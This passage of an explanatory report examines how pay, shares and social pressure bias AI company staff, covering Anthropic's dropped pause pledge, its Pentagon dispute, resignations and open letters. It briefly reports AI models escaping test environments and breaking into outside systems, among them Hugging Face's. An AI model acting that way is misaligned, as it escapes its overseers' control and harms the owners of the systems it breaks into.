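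Carlsmith accepted the critic's main point. He added that equity can bias what people want as well as what they believe, because an employee may know which decision is best for the world and still prefer the one that is best for shareholders. He thought refusing the shares would help a great deal, although someone on a cash salary may also keep quiet to protect it. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he wanted security, freedom to choose his future work, and money for his family and perhaps for raising children. He decided to accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough to receive it, and to give it up later if he changed his mind.

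Carlsmith deserves credit for admitting that he wanted some of the money for himself. The weak part of his plan is its timing. Employees own their equity only once it vests, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees have to stay six months for that to happen. Carlsmith planned to start in mid-November 2025, so if the same rule applied to him, he would have become a shareholder around May 2026. He would then have to decide whether to give up shares he already owned, while working among other shareholders. Refusing the money would probably have been easiest before he had it.

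Other arrangements could make the choice less stark. Carlsmith considered whether companies should pay safety staff in cash but match their colleagues' total pay. He worried that if safety staff simply earned less, researchers who care about both safety and money would move to capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. Equal pay in cash avoids that problem. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that employees of Google DeepMind or Meta receive publicly traded shares, while those at Anthropic and OpenAI could sell theirs only rarely. A DeepMind researcher can therefore reduce her conflict of interest by selling her shares, without giving up any pay.

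### Red lines and a board that can make you quit

Carlsmith mostly has to judge for himself whether his safeguards are working. Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, and Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, discussed some stricter safeguards in *Debate*. They assigned the sides at random and warned that the views they argued were not necessarily their own. Pace argued that it can be ethical to work for a company that advances AI capabilities, and Chan argued that it is not.

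Chan argued that financial and social incentives stop people at these companies from thinking clearly, so that options such as pausing AI development become unthinkable. He said some people join hoping to gain power and use it well, but "almost no one remains incorruptible", and they are always tempted to wait for a better moment to act. He also claimed that companies tend to hire agreeable people, who are more likely to give in to these pressures. He gave no figures for any of this, and his task was to make the strongest case he could in under two hours, so his claim about incorruptibility is best read as a hypothesis.

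Pace replied that some people could give themselves much better incentives if they tried. Before joining, they could publish which events would make them resign. They could also appoint a personal board of three people outside the company, meet it every quarter and agree to quit if two of the three told them to. He suggested himself, Chan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose resignation had been influential. Pace thought that if a company refused to hire someone because of such an arrangement, it would be a sign nobody could work there ethically.

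Chan doubted that many people would agree to this, or that companies would hire them if they did. He said that few people make such explicit commitments, and he did not think many of those people keep them. Both men thought the idea was worth testing.

Publishing a red line makes it harder to move it without noticing. The researcher who told her friends in 2023 that she would resign over an untested release was the only person who could enforce that red line. A board might have asked her in 2026 why she was still there, but it would have to rely largely on her own account because she could not share confidential information. No court is likely to make her resign if the board says she should. The choice of members also matters, because a board of three close friends at the same company would share her incentives, and a board of three campaigners against AI companies might tell her to quit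 at the first meeting.

Some red lines also leave more room for interpretation than others. One Anthropic employee has published a sample of personal commitments, some written before joining. The employee would quit if Anthropic abolished the trust that helps to choose its board without a good replacement, if it severely or wilfully broke its safety policy, or if it seemed on balance bad for the world. Anyone can check whether the trust still exists, but whether a company is bad for the world is a much vaguer question that leaves room for wishful thinking. The employee marked some lines as hard and others as matters of judgement, and promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or to keep quiet.

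Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Michael Dickens, a reader of his announcement, asked what conditions would make that a good idea. Carlsmith had not named any in the announcement, but he had promised that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he would try to admit it and leave.

### Refusing every time or judging each case

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero, who writes about the dangers of AI, whether they should work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that speeds up the arrival of superhuman AI, and that none of them is on course to make it safe. He thinks most of their safety work helps them keep building bigger models or gives them an excuse to. For example, training models on people's feedback made them better behaved, but it also made chatbots easier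 to sell.

Rogero rejects the usual reasons for joining. Someone who hopes to raise the alarm from inside may never be senior enough to see the important evidence. She will probably get only one chance to use it, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Someone who wants experience must already be very capable to get an offer, and could do good research elsewhere. Others argue that a safety-minded engineer would speed things up no more than whoever would otherwise get the job. Even if that is true, Rogero says, he would not want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job.

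His case is strongest against jobs that make models more powerful and weaker against work that reduces a specific danger, such as preventing the theft of a model, which would be useful even at a reckless company.

80,000 Hours recommends some of these jobs, and its overall verdict is "it's complicated". It advises people to avoid most roles at these companies, including those in marketing and fundraising, unless they have great confidence in the leadership. The original 2023 article warned that people could change their minds without meeting an argument they would endorse. 80,000 Hours revised the article in 2024 because events had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). A newer page, *What should you do next?*, encourages people already at these companies to use their rare influence, which may soon disappear.

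80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and that his wife owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is one more reason to hear from someone like Rogero as well, though it doesn't show that the organisation's advice is wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust people's judgement of their own case. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 100 worried researchers have job offers, and 30 would reduce the danger while 70 would increase it, each by the same amount. If 80% of each group judge correctly which group they are in, 24 helpful people and 14 harmful ones will join, which is better than if everyone refused. But if the salary and the excitement convince 90% of each group that they would be helpful, 27 helpful people and 63 harmful ones will join, and Rogero's rule would have been much better.

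80,000 Hours says these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. That is sensible, but applicants are badly placed to judge their own sensitivity. A former colleague who has seen an applicant disagree with a boss would be a better judge. The organisation also advises people to be ready to quit, to notice if the company moves them into a more harmful role, and to keep friends outside the company so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. Those friends will help more if an applicant asks for their opinion before accepting the offer, and tells them then what would make her leave.

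## Anthropic's pause pledge and its refusal of Pentagon terms

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped one of its own red lines, a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not make them safe enough. The same month it held to another by refusing terms that it said would let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Neither a general decline in values nor a general devotion to principle can explain both decisions, since the same leaders made them.

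### What the pledge required

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for models that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. The rules sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 3 model might, for example, substantially help someone build a biological weapon, so the company would need security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model.

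Anthropic promised to test a model for the next level's dangers whenever the effective computing power used to train it had quadrupled, and at least every three months. If the model was close to the next level and the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

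The pledge changed in stages, and most of the changes concerned competitors. The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before Anthropic dropped the pledge, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the 2025 version on 24 February.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | How competitors' conduct could change this |
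|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not take the precautions for a model's level | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development |
| May 2025 | If a model in training matched one that needed level 3 security, and that security was not in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
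| February 2026 | If it was clearly ahead of every rival and could not show that the risk was contained, or if every rival at its level could show this and Anthropic lagged behind them | The promise to delay applies only in those two situations |

The 2026 promises cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close to building such a model and one of them is careless. Many people who welcomed the original pledge feared this kind of race.

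### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to take the precautions needed at higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

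Anthropic added that it could have formally kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. That is a fair point in its favour, since quietly weakening the pledge would have attracted much less criticism.

The first and third reasons don't justify dropping the pledge by themselves. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached level 3, it took the precautions anyway, and it could have promised to keep doing so. The 2023 policy already required it to stop if the precautions at a higher level proved impossible. The case for the change therefore depends on what competitors would do during a pause. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if a careful developer stops and others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported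 that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

This could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless ones have a 5% chance each, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 11.6%

If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 9.8%. But if its absence makes the other two more reckless and raises their chances from 5% to more than about 6% each, the pause makes the world more dangerous. Nobody can measure the difference between 5% and 6%. The people estimating it at Anthropic would also lose a lot of money and influence if they concluded a pause was worthwhile.

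Competition was not new to Anthropic, whose founders had come from a competitor. The company had already said in a footnote to its 2023 policy that it would not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for releasing dangerous ones of its own. Anthropic also concedes in the 2026 policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful company pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

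Anthropic had hoped that by the time the hardest requirements applied, the world would see the danger and help. It had since learned that governments were not about to make everyone stop. That is a legitimate reason to revise a plan, though the revision also served the company's interests.

### Whether it was a promise

Anthropic did not break the pledge in the narrow sense, because its policy had always allowed amendments and the company changed the rule before reaching the higher levels that worried it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, makes this point and notes that earlier versions of the policy said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

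The same post accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. He had asked them about a separate, suspected promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities, and they had offered the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. If he is right, staff used the pledge to reassure critics while the company kept the power to withdraw it.

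Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West said outsiders had understood the pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed it could no longer control them.

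The change also weakened the red line of the employee who had promised to quit over a severe or wilful breach of the safety policy. Dropping the pause pledge by the proper procedure does not breach the policy, so the company could change what counted as crossing the red line without the employee's involvement. The change would not have affected a red line that quoted the 2023 wording.

Anthropic offered new checks in exchange. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and METR has since reviewed part of one. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the danger from other developers, it has to explain the comparison in the report. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These rules make the company's reasoning easier to criticise,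 but they don't require it to stop.

### Samin's charge of drift and an employee's reply

In November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped the pledge, Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, accused the company's leaders of abandoning their commitments. He wrote that two early investors had left talks with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier. Some employees have replied that the company never explicitly committed not to do so.

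Samin also found that Anthropic had removed promises from its safety policy without announcing it, including the one to plan its finances for a pause. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promises only to prepare procedures for pausing and "set expectations with internal stakeholders". His other complaints were about lobbying. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing, but Anthropic later opposed parts of a California bill that would have let the state act before a disaster. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to write them into law.

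Samin thought the pattern mattered more than any single case. He argued that if the leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind should go in various directions, but the changes consistently made the company less cautious. If six changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six reducing caution would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

The changes were not independent, though, because one disappointment, such as slow government action, could lead a company to loosen several promises at once. A company that starts with unusually strict promises also has more room to relax them than to tighten them. Samin also chose the examples. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure they were necessary, and its policy now bars agreements that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns. The policy change came only after outsiders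 had exposed the secret agreements.

Samin asked employees whether Anthropic's leaders would keep their promises if this meant falling behind, and whether they would draw attention to the promises they dropped. Soon afterwards, in February 2026, the leaders gave up their most important promise largely because of competition, as he had feared, but they announced it and explained why.

Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models, gave a milder explanation. Thomas thought it extremely implausible that the leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff while really pursuing profit, because too many employees had already quit OpenAI in protest at such behaviour for a conspiracy to last. It was much more likely, Thomas thought, that the leaders meant well but held mistaken or biased beliefs about what would help the mission, or reported things selectively in ways that did not feel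 to them like deception. Thomas also listed ordinary failures, such as poor oversight of less committed staff and forgotten tasks.

Thomas was answering another reader, who had summarized the argument as if leaders must either be trustworthy or be deceiving their staff. Samin also rejected that summary and said Thomas's list was closer to his own view. So they disagree more about how bad the situation is than about what is happening.

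Thomas clears the leaders of lying but concedes much of what this report is examining. Kunda's work and the auditor experiments would lead us to expect biased beliefs and self-serving reports that feel honest. These may be harder to correct than lies, because a liar knows which facts he is hiding. The presence of former OpenAI protesters at Anthropic is good evidence against a conspiracy but not against a shared bias, because they have the same employer and mission as everyone else there, and many presumably own shares. Also, people troubled enough to resign, as Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon did, are no longer there to argue inside the company.

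### The refusal

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later talks, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

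In February 2026 President Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, but Amodei did not back down. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other parts of the federal government can still buy it. Anthropic therefore stands to lose business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

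During the dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. If every leading company refused, none would gain an advantage over the others.

The Pentagon's case was about reliability. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the department feared that the company might alter the model to block tasks that the department believed its contract allowed. That is a reasonable worry for an army during an operation. One can also argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons a country uses. But a customer with these worries can buy from someone else, which is a much milder response than blacklisting the supplier.

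Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an ABC News report carried by Formosa Deportiva. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

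### Why one line held and the other did not

The Pentagon's terms required Anthropic to do something specific, and everyone would have known if it had agreed. The pause pledge was meant to work the same way, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger. But in practice someone had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, and under the 2025 policy the chief executive and one other officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The difference between the two cases is one of degree, because "fully autonomous" is vague too. A weapon might count as supervised if an officer approves 500 targets in ten minutes.

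The pressure also came from different directions. A company that yields to a government's threats can feel that it is giving in. Competitors make no demands, but their presence lets a company argue that someone worse will do the work if it doesn't. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it could have made the same argument for accepting them. Another company could supply the military with fewer restrictions, much as a chemist with no scruples would take George's job, and Anthropic would then have no say in how the military used AI.

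Anthropic could defend treating the two cases differently on the grounds that its mission depends on staying among the leading developers, but not on having the Pentagon as a customer. By this account, its values did not change in February 2026, because it had always cared most about having influence as a leading developer. This defence is consistent, but it suggests that the 2023 pledge never described the company's priorities accurately. The defence is also hard to distinguish from the drift in which helping the company succeed replaces the original purpose of preventing harm.

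Refusing the Pentagon's terms probably won Anthropic some approval, including from people at Google and OpenAI whom it might like to hire. Pausing might have won praise from safety researchers, but investors and customers would have been less pleased. The difference in financial risk was even larger, because Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and keep selling its models to everyone else, whereas a long pause would have threatened the product the whole company depends on.

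All of these differences made refusing the Pentagon's terms easier than keeping the pause pledge, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most. The refusal is still good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up something for their stated values, since they could have kept the contract by signing, but it doesn't show that they would make the much larger sacrifice of a pause.

### After the break-ins

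In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the kind of incident Samuel Marks cited in his public warning that September. Anthropic's 2023 policy had listed models acting on their own against their designers' intentions as one of two main sources of catastrophic risk. The break-ins did not lead Anthropic to restore its unconditional pledge to pause, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix that makes its commitments depend on competitors.

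On 30 November, hours before Altman and Brockman proposed limits for the whole industry, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. The policy requires a delay in two situations, but neither seems to have applied, because Anthropic had close rivals and nobody had shown that all of them had the risks under control. If Amodei delayed the model for safety, he did voluntarily what the company had said in February it could not promise to do. That would count against both the idea that the leaders no longer care about the risk and Kaplan's claim that stopping helps nobody.

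A voluntary delay is still less useful to outsiders than the old pledge. Under the 2023 policy, they could have asked whether the missing precautions were in place before training resumed. Without such a rule, Anthropic can end the delay whenever its leaders decide that waiting is riskier than continuing.

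## Resignations, silence and open letters among AI company staff

Outsiders can't attend the meeting where a company's leaders decide whether to end a delay, so they rely on employees to tell them what the leaders think. But employees have contracts, colleagues and shares to consider before they speak. Anyone who uses employees' public statements to judge whether the work has distorted their beliefs first needs to know how closely the statements match those beliefs.

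### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Until May 2024, it told departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep units that had already vested. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and it forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms that month and reported that OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could sell their units for cash.

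Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned in April. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* reports that he had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and that he refused to sign so he could stay free to criticise the company. He expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

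After Piper's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave it similar powers, although chief executives sign many things they haven't read closely. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. His refusal to sign is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he believed at the time that he had lost the money.

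OpenAI's threat could deter criticism even if the company never carried it out. Suppose a former employee with $1.7 million in vested units thinks there is a 20% chance of losing them if she publishes a critical article. Her expected loss is 0.2 × $1.7 million = $340,000, and she will probably leave the article to someone else. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether she was silent because she was content or because she feared losing her units. The silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 was therefore weak evidence that they had few complaints.

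In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

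### Leaving in order to publish

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 without accusing the company of anything. He wrote in a blog post that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the subjects he thought important. He thought some restrictions were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him.

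He also wanted to be "less biased". He said it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he was sure some bias had entered his analysis despite his efforts to keep it out. Few people say this about their own published work, but he may still have underestimated his bias, as the hired agents in the company-sale experiments did. Leaving would not have removed it immediately, since he kept his memories and presumably his friends.

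Review before publication can mislead readers even if every employee is honest. Suppose a company's researchers honestly write ten papers, five reassuring and five alarming. The reviewers approve all five reassuring papers but only two of the alarming ones, because the other three might reveal confidential information. The public then sees five reassuring papers and two alarming ones, although the researchers wrote equal numbers of each. Joe Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic requires the company's approval only for what he writes about his work there. This avoids only part of the problem, because that work is what outsiders know least about.

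### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic and had worked there on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left the company on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society at large, and in the organisation, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

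Of the people who have resigned with public warnings, Sharma comes closest to reporting that his own values had eroded. But he described values that he still held and found hard to act on, which resembles Robert Wilson's account of Los Alamos more than a change in what he cared about. He also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions, and said the world was in danger from a set of connected crises that went well beyond AI.

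Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter as "extreme vagueposting", and Sharma gave no example of a value that he or Anthropic had set aside. He partly explained this in a footnote, which said he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability. He would have liked to share them, but although he was free to criticise Anthropic, confidentiality agreements prevented him from publishing this evidence. Fifteen days after he left, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. That may be one of the pressures he had in mind, but he did not mention it.

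### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing pretraining research, which makes models more capable. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan reported that he announced it on Monday, but *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his post, which is timestamped 12:04 a.m. Universal Time on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday afternoon in California.

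Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He thought that OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff had but were racing to be first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

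Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity there would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that the sale could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Coxon's timing makes hype a poor explanation of his warning, though many critics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which might benefit from damage to Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI's staff at least as harshly.

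Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". By Coxon's account it was four months, and Bremmer ignored Coxon's time at OpenAI. Even so, the objection has some force against what Coxon said about Anthropic's culture. Four months is probably too short to learn how the company behaves when safety and profit conflict, though it is long enough to hear colleagues express fear at lunch.

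Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. His resignation is therefore evidence of what someone who knew the people involved expected to happen, not of misconduct.

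Coxon said that there "sometimes" seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is consistent with motivated reasoning about competitors. But competitors can also be dangerous, and Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff took the stakes less seriously than Anthropic's did.

### O'Callahan and the purpose of the chips

Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer known for a widely used debugging tool, joined Google in 2022 and announced on 25 September 2026 that he was leaving. He had worked on tools for designing computer chips, several steps removed from training models. But his team's goal was to "make AI much cheaper and low-latency", meaning faster to respond, and he had concluded that this wasn't good for people. Financial Express quotes him as calling the leading companies' pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible".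 He was not certain that it would end in disaster, but he considered the risk real and alarming.

O'Callahan wrote that "being paid handsomely to solve fun puzzles" had been a great perk. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos enjoyed their puzzles too, and someone who does could spend years making a tool work better without asking what people would use it for. O'Callahan looked for another project at Google that wouldn't speed up AI, but found a move practically impossible. He admitted that leaving would make very little difference, since millions of people were contributing to the same goal. But he said a small effect was still not "no impact", and Glover's example of the 100 bandits supports him.

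O'Callahan denied that September's other resignations had influenced him. He had long planned to resign before a backpacking trip with friends. A journalist counting the month's departures could easily have treated his as the next in a wave that Coxon started.

### What his colleagues wrote after Coxon resigned

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of the chance of extinction and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. That admission is more telling than the estimate, because many people have given such estimates but few employees say publicly that the department they lead has no solution to its main problem.

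Marks, writing in a personal capacity, called Coxon's thread very worth reading. He described the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He also wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

Others followed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists nine AI researchers who raised the alarm that week and asks what took them so long. Six of them still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One of the six, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, said his post might get him "into (more) trouble".

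These replies are good evidence against the idea that employees are too afraid to speak, but also evidence that many had been saying less than they believed, if they spoke up only after a colleague resigned. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five colleagues all think their company is reckless. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. Now suppose the second is slightly more timid and waits for two people. Then only the first speaks, and the public hears from one person who seems like a crank, even though all five hold the same beliefs as before.

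Sharma's resignation in February drew no comparable public support from Anthropic staff, but this does not show that they disagreed with him then. His letter was harder to endorse because it contained few claims that anyone could confirm. His colleagues' beliefs may also have changed by September, because the companies' models had broken into real systems over the summer.

Marks's claim that senior employees are generally more concerned may reflect who feels free to talk. A research lead who could easily get a job at a competitor can tell a colleague that she is frightened, but a new recruit who hopes for promotion may keep quiet. Marks would then hear more fear from senior people even if both groups were equally afraid. An anonymous survey broken down by seniority would help to settle this, but Marks cited none.

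### Fear in private and moderation in public

Nobody can check what executives told Coxon in private, but their public record is more candid than his complaint suggests. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon himself told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting potential human extinction. The gap he described is therefore mostly a difference in emphasis. If a leader mentions extinction in a signed statement but spends most interviews on medicine and productivity, listeners will reasonably conclude that the danger isn't pressing.

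Amodei used a stronger word than Coxon when he said in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. But in the same answer he said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and had been criticising the whole industry's pace, not Anthropic. Coxon did think that Anthropic understood the danger best, but he had opened his thread by saying that neither company was acting responsibly, which Amodei left out. This omission is a small example of the softening that Coxon described, though Amodei may just have remembered the compliment better than the criticism.

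Some outsiders think the public statements are too dramatic. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attributes the companies' pursuit of dangerous systems to a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He also accuses the employees of declaring that they have no interest in stopping. That is unfair to Marks, who said that many wanted to slow down and that he stayed to make extinction less likely. But Newport's suspicion about ideology fits Kahan and colleagues' findings on beliefs that mark group membership. Among colleagues who all have an estimate of the probability of doom, giving a high one may be easy. If so, Hubinger's post required less courage inside Anthropic than it would have at most companies, particularly since his chief executive soon agreed with Coxon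 too.

What employees say to others can thus understate or overstate their fear. An employee has reasons to sound calmer than she is when talking to investors, and more frightened than she is when talking to worried friends.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. The week before, people had learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop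 the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 (24%) did not. Coxon, O'Callahan, Hubinger and Carlsmith were among the named. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

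The letter differed from the one in 2024 in ways that made it much easier to sign.

| | "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Who would have to act | AI companies | The US government |
| Mentions human extinction | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's position | Did not sign up to its demands | Endorsed it |

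Anthropic also endorsed the 2026 letter, and Amodei signed it. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, which takes no courage and might help their careers. The letter is therefore weak evidence of whether staff would contradict their employers. But many staff were willing to put their names to a worry that companies might once have preferred to keep quiet.

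It is harder to tell why a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. They may have feared managers, future employers or investors, even though their leaders supported the letter. But some people avoid publicity whatever the subject, and others may have worried about online harassment by strangers. The endorsements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so staff at Google or Meta may have felt less protected. Comparing the share of anonymous signatures at each company could help explain them. If the share was as high at Anthropic as at Meta, it is less likely that people stayed anonymous because they feared their own employer.

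In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Some of the most senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Chief executive and several co-founders |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Chief scientist and chief research officer |
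| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | DeepMind's chief strategy officer and head of AI safety |

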